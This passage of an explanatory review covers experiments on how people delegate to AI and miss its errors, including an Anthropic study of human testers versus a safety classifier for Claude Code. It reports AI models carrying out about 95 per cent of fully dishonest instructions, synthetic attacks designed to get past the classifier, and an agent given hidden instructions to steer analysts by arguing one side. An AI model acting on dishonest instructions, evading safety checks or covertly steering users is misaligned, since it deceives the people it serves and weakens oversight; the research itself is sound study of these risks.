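| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

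Full delegation was rare at trust ratings below 3, and even at the highest rating, most participants wanted to check. Trust therefore seems close to necessary for full delegation in this group, but far from sufficient.

The percentages don't predict how often people would really check. Checking takes effort, but participants could choose "with a check" without doing any, because the choice was about a future video that they never had to summarise. The percentages also depend on what the researchers showed participants. Nearly half saw correct answers from the dataset labelled as AI output, and some of the others saw deliberate errors.

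In an exploratory analysis, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22 per cent with each successive video, without a matching rise in trust. Over the whole session that would roughly triple the odds, but the margin of error is wide enough to include almost no change. The increase may reflect habit, but it could also reflect tiredness or greater familiarity with the task.

### Similar beliefs, different choices

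Colaiacovo and Koning (2026), in *Delegating to AI*, a Harvard Business School working paper, tested whether managers who agree about an AI agent's ability give it the same work. The participants were 199 founders of North American technology start-ups, who estimated how often AI could handle a customer-service enquiry as well as a skilled person. They also gave the probability that they would assign such work under each of three arrangements. The averages were 42 per cent for a person alone, 74 per cent for a person working with AI, and 39 per cent for AI alone. These add up to more than 100 because founders rated each arrangement separately.

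Founders who rated the AI more highly were more willing to let it work alone, but willingness varied widely among founders with similar ratings. Among those who thought AI could match a person on about half of enquiries, some would readily let it work alone and others would not.

Colaiacovo and Koning also randomly gave founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance in customer service. Compared with the pessimistic information, the optimistic information raised founders' beliefs about AI's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points. So information about performance changes what founders say they would do, most likely because it changes their beliefs. But most of the differences between founders remained after they had all revised their beliefs.

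Some of that difference may come from the stakes. A founder whose three largest customers provide most of the revenue has more to lose from a rude or mistaken reply than one with thousands of small customers, even if both expect the same error rate. Founders may also differ in how they view blame, or in how much they want to hear from customers directly. The experiment didn't test these explanations. It also covered only one kind of work, the choice was hypothetical, and the participants mostly run software companies and already know AI well.

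### Sharing work with an AI partner

Handing a colleague most of a job can feel unfair, and the colleague may expect a favour in return. An AI partner removes much of that social pressure. To examine the difference, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 people in the United States with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement.

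Ju and Aral measured delegation as the partner's share of the text. That share averages 50 per cent when two people work together, because each is the other's partner. AI partners produced 58 per cent, so participants delegated about 17 per cent more work to AI partners than to human ones. Participants with an AI partner also made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text.

Participants paired with an agent delegated the writing but still directed the work, much as Ruth does with her invoice rules. They sent 56 per cent more messages than people in human pairs, and more of those messages were about the task. One participant asked for an image of "a professional looking person at a desk". In the minutes after a participant praised the agent's work, the agent's share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points. Praise had no clear effect of this kind in human pairs.

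The agent's share is still an imperfect measure of how much people chose to hand over. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to decide whether to act, so an agent that often chose to act could write a lot without anyone asking. Ju and Aral also attributed text to the agent when more than ten characters appeared at once, which could include text that a participant pasted in.

The effects on the advertisements were mixed:

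| | AI partner compared with human partner |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 50% more |
| Text quality, on a seven-point scale | 0.32 points higher |
| Image quality, on the same scale | 0.14 points lower |
| Variety of text | Lower |
| Click-through rate on X | No clear difference |

The gain in output is per person. Two people working together still submitted more advertisements than one person working with the agent. No participants worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much more a person produced with the agent than they would have alone.

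Participants who delegated more to the AI produced better text but no better images, and their text was more alike. These are associations, because Ju and Aral randomised whether the partner was a human or an AI, not how much participants delegated. They did not tell participants which partner they had until the end, but about 95 per cent of those with an AI partner guessed correctly. People who recognised the AI sent more task-focused messages and may have delegated slightly more, but this could be because they were already comfortable using AI.

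### Vague instructions and blame

Delegation can also let people benefit from something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-rolling game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants watched ten rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number they reported. The true rolls were worth 35 cents and ten sixes were worth 60, so participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

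In one study of 597 people, some reported die rolls themselves and the others had a simple program report for them. Of those using the program, some wrote its rules, stating what to report for each number. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on. The rest gave it only a goal, by turning a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
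|---|---|
| The participant reported them | About 95% |
| The participant wrote the program's rules | About 75% |
| The participant chose its training data | About 50% |
| The participant set its goal | About 15% |

A person writing rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 1, while a person who turns a dial towards profit does not. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial's vagueness makes cheating easier because people can benefit from it without openly asking for it. In the terms used earlier, the participant makes a planning decision about the goal and leaves the dishonesty to the program as a detail of execution.

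The same thing could happen with invoices. A manager who is unwilling to write the rule "dispute valid invoices to delay payment" might be more comfortable telling an agent to keep as much cash in the company as possible this month, and not asking how it did so.

The 15 per cent figure probably overstates the drop in honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant choosing at random would have landed on it about 14 per cent of the time. Someone who set the dial one step from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The pattern also appeared when the researchers analysed the reported numbers and when they relabelled the dial, but neither test shows what each person intended. Honesty still fell by 20 percentage points between self-reporting and writing rules, and that comparison is easier to interpret because both required an exact report for each roll.

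People might also delegate to avoid blame for cheating. If so, more of them should delegate when their instructions can be vague. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to use the program, and about half delegated however they had to instruct it. The chance to be vague did change what people asked for.

The results were less stark when participants instructed agents in ordinary language, as most people now do. About a quarter of those who wrote their own instructions for the die-roll task asked for some cheating, much like the people who wrote rules. Participants asked for no more cheating from an AI system than from another person. But human agents carried out well under half of the fully dishonest instructions, even though they would have earned more by complying, while the AI models carried out about 95 per cent. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figure is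 a poor guide to what current ones would do. Still, the comparison suggests that a manager who replaces a subordinate with software can lose someone who might refuse a dishonest instruction.

Delegation can make people more cooperative as well as more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more through artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes earlier work by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people sharing money tended to choose human agents who would give the least away. What people want from an agent therefore depends on the situation as well as on whether it is a machine.

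Blame can discourage delegation too. The remote workers in Almog's experiment followed AI advice less when an evaluator could see them doing so. People may hand a questionable decision to an agent to avoid blame, but make a routine decision themselves when they want credit for it. An experiment could test this by varying who learns about the delegation and who has to answer for a mistake.

### Small stakes and short sessions

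None of these experiments varied the cost of an error, and the amounts involved were small.

| Task | What people could hand over | What they could gain | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, trips and pictures | One answer at a time | A bonus of up to £3 | 30 items |
| Trivia | The right to answer for the team | Points, and prizes of $50 to $150 for the top teams | About two hours a session |
| Video questions | Nothing yet, only a stated plan | No payment | Seven videos |
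| Advertisements | Part of the writing and design | $9, and a chance of $100 | 40 minutes |
| Die rolls | The reporting of ten rolls | Up to 60 cents | Ten rolls |

The comparisons are still useful despite the small stakes, because participants in the die-roll study faced the same few cents however they gave their instructions, so money can't explain why the groups differed. But the percentages may not apply to a workplace. Larger stakes would make an uncaught error worse, which would favour checking, but they would also increase the profit from cheating and the value of having an agent to blame. Since these effects push in different directions, we can't predict the result with larger stakes by scaling up an experiment over pennies. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) notes that earlier survey research has linked delegation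 to perceived risk, but much of that research used hypothetical situations, and people may choose differently in real ones.

Short sessions can show how people respond to an agent's first successes and mistakes, but not the habits they form over months. They also tend to provide feedback that real work lacks. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study saw the correct answer after every item, including those they had left to the AI, and still changed their beliefs at half the expected speed. Lena doesn't get this feedback, so if she approves a wrong invoice and the supplier says nothing, she will probably count it as another success.

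The experiments also gave people a narrower choice than they have with an agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that in most earlier studies, researchers chose the tasks and a person made the final decision with the AI's advice. An agent at work may plan a job and carry out dozens of steps, and the person can intervene at any of them. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording how much of a task someone hands over, what they then inspect or correct, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. They haven't yet tested the method, but it could distinguish Ruth from Lena.

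## Experiments on whether people catch an AI system's errors

Deferring to an AI system is sometimes the right choice, but an experiment that records only whether people deferred can't show when it was. Researchers therefore also use tasks with known right answers and count how often people accept a wrong answer from the AI.

Researchers usually plant errors. Suppose a researcher gives Omar 100 invoices, ten of them for goods that never arrived, and an agent that marks all 100 as matched. Omar approves eight of the ten bad invoices. Some of those approvals may not be deference, because the delivery notes are hard to read and he might have missed six of the eight without the agent. The agent would then account for only two of his mistakes. To measure the agent's effect, the researcher needs another group to check the same invoices without it. Alternatively, the researcher can give everyone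 the same wrong result, telling half of them that an agent produced it and the other half that a colleague did. Any difference between the two halves must then come from what people believe about the source.

### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used this method to study automation bias in the 1990s, before AI agents existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked people to carry out a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually but not always right. When the computer failed to report a problem, the people using it did worse than those who had to watch the instruments without one. Some also followed a wrong recommendation even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

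An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when Omar pays a duplicate invoice that the agent didn't flag. An error of commission is acting on the system's wrong advice, as when he disputes a valid bill because the agent wrongly reported an overcharge. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found both kinds of error among experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent them.

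Most recent experiments with AI measure only errors of commission, in which people accept a wrong answer, because participants see an answer and then accept or reject it. An agent at work also chooses what to report, so these experiments leave out the risk that people miss a problem the agent didn't report.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. In the first study, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting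 wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It gave a short explanation with both kinds of answer.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. But the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure that directly. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that many people reach unaided, and participants working alone got 54 per cent of the questions wrong. The figure would therefore include anyone who worked out "10 cents" themselves and then saw the chatbot give the same answer.

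People working alone answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly. With a chatbot that gave wrong answers, the share fell to 32 per cent, even though participants ignored it on nearly half the questions. If the chatbot made no difference when they ignored it, it must have lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points when they consulted it. So roughly a third of the wrong answers they accepted replaced a right answer they would have reached alone.

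In a later study, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right.

| Share of answers that were right | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Later study, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Later study, bonus and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

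The bonus and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, from 20 to 42 per cent. They also made people more accurate when they answered without the chatbot. Participants still did much worse when the chatbot gave them a wrong answer than when they had no chatbot.

The average scores complicate the paper's warning. Without a bonus or feedback, participants who could use the chatbot got about half the questions right in both studies, slightly better than people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Deferring did little harm to their average score because they were not very good at the questions themselves. Once the bonus and feedback raised unaided scores to 64 per cent, the chatbot no longer helped.

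People given 30 seconds a question did worse than people with unlimited time, whether or not they had the chatbot, but they followed its wrong answers about as often.

### Recruiters with a better AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested the economists' prediction that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, and so knew which decisions were right.

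Some recruiters had no AI. The others had a system that was right about 75 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of the time, or always, and they knew which level of accuracy to expect. Recruiters learned whether they were right on the first 12 applications but not on the remaining 32, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85 per cent system spent less time and effort on each application than those with the 75 per cent system. They were also more likely to accept its recommendations, and their assessments were less accurate. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

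The drop in effort is easier to believe than the drop in accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the share of right decisions from the paper's results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters using it |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 85% | 74% |

The gap between the two groups with AI is only one percentage point. It is clearer on a score that also accounts for recruiters' confidence, but even there it is barely statistically significant. The instructions also differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, recruiters read that the better system had performed "very well" and the other "well", and this wording could have changed their behaviour.

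A larger problem is that recruiters with the better system were right 74 per cent of the time, but would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They must have rejected correct recommendations on at least ten of every 100 applications. Collins concludes that it would be better to take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one than to make them pay more attention.

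That conclusion depends on what a person can add. A recruiter who rereads a CV repeats the AI's task less accurately. Keeping Ruth attentive is worthwhile because she can compare a supplier's bank details with the ones on file, which is more reliable than the agent's judgment.

### Experience with AI and experience of the job

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should.

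The researchers tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a suggestion, which the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

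The results followed the predicted curve. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice could be right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The estimate for people with the most background in AI is also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

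A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured errors more directly. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, who did the task with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, the cadets changed to a wrong answer after AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the other group. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

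The cadets had been right 77 per cent of the time during practice and the public 52 per cent, so part of the cadets' advantage could be skill at recognising aircraft. The difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the researchers can't show that military training caused it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the public answered before ChatGPT had made AI familiar.

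Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of rounds it covers, it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) studied people doing their own jobs, which neither earlier experiment did. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a student's work with a wrong mark and could correct it. Some read that another teacher had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. The news site Silicon Canals describes an example in which the student received five marks for answers worth eight, and everything a teacher needed to spot the error was on the screen.

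The label made little difference when the mark was too generous, but teachers were less likely to correct a mark that was too harsh if they thought it came from AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, this widened the "grading fairness gap", a measure of how far teachers' revised marks were from fair ones, by 22 per cent. That figure is the increase in the size of the gap, not in the number of uncorrected errors. For example, if teachers' marks were one point too low on average when they thought a colleague had done the marking, they would be 1.22 points too low when they thought it was AI.

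The teachers who saw a harsh mark all faced the same error, so the label must have caused the difference. Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness from an AI system as a sign of competence, but this explanation is less certain because the experiment varied only the label and the direction of the error.

Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. This may still be consistent with Horowitz and Kahn, whose most knowledgeable participants relied on AI least. People can feel confident with technology without knowing how AI fails, so many of these teachers may belong in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

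Doctors' professional knowledge didn't help them catch an AI system's errors in experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas. The doctors gave a treatment to fictitious patients whom the system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. They could have seen from the outcomes that the classification made no difference. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment. The doctors failed to notice this and did no better than lay people had in an earlier study, according to the health news site DHInsights.

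### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The experiment that most closely resembles supervising an agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before running a command that could have serious effects, and the user approves or rejects the command. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems.

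Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew it was a coding study but not that it would measure how they handled permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout.

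Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures in an announcement that auto mode would become the default for many customers. The company benefits if people accept that change, because auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption. Independent researchers haven't repeated the experiment.

The setting also made careful review less likely. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk. Checking took effort, and missing a dangerous command did them little or no harm, so skipping the check could be rational. Developers have more reason to read the prompt when they could lose their own work. Users of the real product approve 97 per cent of prompts, but most of those are probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous ones they would catch.

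The decline over the session looks like complacency, since testers had seen dozens of harmless prompts by the time they reached the dangerous one. Tiredness or a wish to finish could also explain it. To separate these causes, researchers could give some testers a few obviously bad prompts early in the session. If testers stop looking because everything has been safe, those prompts should keep them alert, but if they are tired, the prompts shouldn't help much.

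Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe commands in this experiment, which limits the comparison between them, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by rejecting everything. Still, testers approved 86 per cent of the commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous, so a company that relied on reviewers working under similar conditions would have very little protection.

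### Whether over-trust is the main cause

People may fail to catch an AI system's errors partly because they trust AI too much. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (*AI & Society*, 2025), treat over-trust as one of several causes, along with people's professional experience, their knowledge of AI and how much work it takes to verify an answer.

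General trust in AI is a hard way to explain why the teachers in Greece accepted harsh marks from a kind of system they said they didn't trust (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). Anthropic's testers may have had no particular opinion of the agent and simply stopped reading.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence. If both opinions are based on the same X-ray, one misleading shadow could make both opinions wrong, so their agreement should add less confidence than agreement between two separate tests.

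Over-trust is therefore not the main cause in every case, which affects the choice of remedy. Making people more suspicious of AI might help some of Shaw and Nave's participants, but it could make the radiologists perform worse, and it would do little for a tester who has stopped reading.

### Warnings, explanations and time to think

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments on the simplest remedy, which is to warn people that the AI can be wrong. Participants pretended to be doctors and classified images of tissue by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images. It was always wrong on ten images with a particular mix of colours and right on the rest. Participants could see the cells for themselves, and people without the AI rarely made mistakes on those images.

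In the first experiment, some participants read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 per cent were correct, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The two later experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the images on which the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | Message | With a message | No message | No AI |
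|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings help, although the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could have been due to chance. The third experiment used the same general warning as the second and found almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. Participants with the AI made about eight times as many mistakes on those images as people without it, whether or not they had seen a warning.

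The warning did seem to help after the AI was switched off in the third experiment. Participants who had seen no warning still misclassified 24 per cent of the affected images, as if they had learned the AI's mistake. Those who had seen the warning misclassified 15 per cent, and those who had never used the AI misclassified 6 per cent.

In the first experiment, participants who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22 per cent of the time. The true figure was 17 per cent, so they had a fair idea of how often it made mistakes, but they still followed many of its wrong suggestions. Neither an overall error rate nor a warning shows people which answers to reject.

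An explanation is specific to the case, so it could in principle do better. Vicente and Matute describe the evidence as mixed: some studies find that explanations reduce over-reliance, and others find that they increase it. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A wrong answer can come with a fluent explanation, as it did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. An explanation helps if it makes checking easier, for example by showing Omar the delivery note beside the order, but if it only says why the agent thinks they match, he has to trust that too.

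Designers can also make people think before they see the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and those who already enjoyed effortful thinking benefited more. If a company used such a design for hundreds of invoices a week, its managers might soon start typing in any answer to reach the next screen.

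Together, the bonus and feedback in Shaw and Nave's study had a larger effect than most warnings, but the study can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. Reviewers rarely get such feedback in real work. Planting errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, would provide it for a small share of cases and show a company how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Handing the check to another machine

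An automatic checker doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it did far better than people. The totals also show what happens if a company uses both:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5 per cent of those it missed, so human review did little to make up for the classifier's misses. The numbers are small, but the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

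Anthropic asked Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to test the classifier with synthetic attacks designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic made changes in response. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of manually approved ones. That supports the experiment, but a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

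Such a checker can restore human direction, depending on how the person uses it. Claude Code lets users add rules for actions that the classifier must always block. Someone like Ruth could direct the agent through the checker by writing those rules, looking at a sample of the actions that the classifier allowed, and changing the rules when she found a mistake. Someone like Lena would turn on auto mode and stop thinking about it. She would probably be safer than when she approved everything herself, but she would be deferring to both the agent and the classifier.

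The checker also covers only part of what a person needs to verify. It can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it isn't designed to detect that an analysis used one fruit fly to represent a whole group. If a company assumes the work is right because the checker allowed it, the company may catch more dangerous actions but fewer poor results.

Users still have to make some decisions themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A user who has been away from the work may not know much about what the agent was doing. But they may also read a rare prompt more carefully than one that follows fifty others. The experiment didn't test people who see only the few cases that a checker can't settle.

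## An experiment on expert decisions that have no single right answer

Ruth lets an invoice exceed its order by up to 2 per cent. She could have defended 1 or 3 per cent just as well. Suppose she had asked the agent what tolerance to use and accepted its sensible argument for 3 per cent. The agent would then have decided how much overcharging the company accepts, and the company would pay some invoices it would otherwise have queried. An auditor looking for mistakes would find none, because 3 per cent is also a reasonable limit.

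Researchers can measure this kind of influence by choosing at random which option the agent favours. People who ignore the agent will choose that option about half the time, so a higher rate means that the agent has influenced them. Experiments that plant wrong answers, like those on automation bias, can't detect this influence, because they measure how often people accept something false. The standard of appropriate reliance doesn't help either, because here both options are acceptable.

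Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which sells the agent they tested, and Herdağdelen took part through its fellows programme.

### A farm programme and five coin flips

The 50 participants had experience in causal inference, which means using statistics to estimate what effect something had. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative that subsidises a voluntary advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. Participants worked with Claude Code for roughly an hour.

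They had four analytical decisions to make before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the researchers' diagram of the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
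| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

The weighting decision shows how two sound choices can lead to opposite advice. Suppose the cooperative has 90 small farms, which gained 6 per cent from the service, and ten large ones, which gained 1 per cent. The large farms grow 70 per cent of the crop. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 5.5 per cent, which clears the board's threshold. If farms count in proportion to what they produce, the gain is 2.5 per cent, which doesn't. An analyst should weight farms equally to find out what the service does for a typical member and by production to find out what it does for total output, but can't determine from the data which of these the cooperative ought to care about.

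For each participant and each of the five decisions, the researchers flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour, and they told the agent the result in hidden instructions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that the agent also had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

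An agent assigned to production weighting could therefore argue, truthfully, that equal weighting lets many tiny farms outvote the few that grow most of the crop. It could leave out the counterargument that a cooperative exists to serve all its members. The agent in the trial seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

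### What the coin flips decided

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. The researchers had also preregistered four estimates, though they filed the plan after 17 participants had already started.

| What the agent's lean might change | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | Below 0.001 |
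| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether participants recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Whether participants abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 points | Below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lean had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The second and third estimates don't meet that threshold.

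The 72 points and the 86 per cent are two measures of the same result. Participants chose an option about 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. Some of those who agreed with the agent would have chosen the same option anyway. If nobody reacted against the agent, its preference determined about 72 per cent of the decisions, and the other 28 per cent were split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing with it.

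The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, perhaps because less remained to decide by then. An analyst with an estimate of 5.5 per cent and a threshold of 3 to 4 per cent has a strong reason to recommend a roll-out whatever the agent prefers. But the earlier choices had helped produce that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the coin flips for the four analytical decisions to predict what each participant would recommend, and were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

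That is a gain of about ten correct predictions in 50, and the result needs to be replicated. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, which leaves about three participants for each, so a prediction rule could easily pick up chance patterns. The explanation is still plausible. An agent that influences how an analyst measures and weights the data doesn't need to influence the conclusion as well.

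Participants who had taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, against about 7 per cent when it agreed. The 60 per cent figure probably rests on few cases. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its view first on 77 per cent of decisions, so a participant could have spoken first on only about 46, and the agent would have disagreed on roughly half of those.

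People with more experience, expertise, education or trust in AI did not reliably follow the agent more or less than others did, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. Expertise did seem to matter in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), which observed 20 professionals using an agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. They could use their knowledge to recognise invalid solutions, whereas the analysts in the cooperative trial could not reject production weighting as an error because it wasn't one.

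### What participants reported afterwards

When the researchers later asked participants to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Poor memory doesn't explain the omission, because participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When rating the recommendation, 52 per cent considered it more their own than the agent's.

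These figures do not prove that the influence was unconscious, although some coverage of the trial treats them as proof. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, describes participants as "completely unconsciously" presenting Claude's analysis as their own. But an analyst who has to justify equal weighting will naturally talk about farms and members, and may see no reason to say who raised the point first. There are also only a few good arguments for equal weighting, so someone who chose it alone would probably use some of the same ones. The near-verbatim passages are harder to explain this way.

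Wright reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but that none suspected the agent's preferences came from a coin toss. They had little chance of finding out, because each of them saw only one agent making one honest case.

People also fail to report influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price influenced their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

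Participants may not have noticed the agent's part, or may not have thought it worth mentioning. Either way, a manager who reads the justification for an analysis will find sound reasons in the analyst's own words and no sign of where they came from. Usage records may also fail to show the agent's influence, since a planning decision can look like the person's own even if a one-sided argument from the agent settled it.

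### Persuaded, or going along

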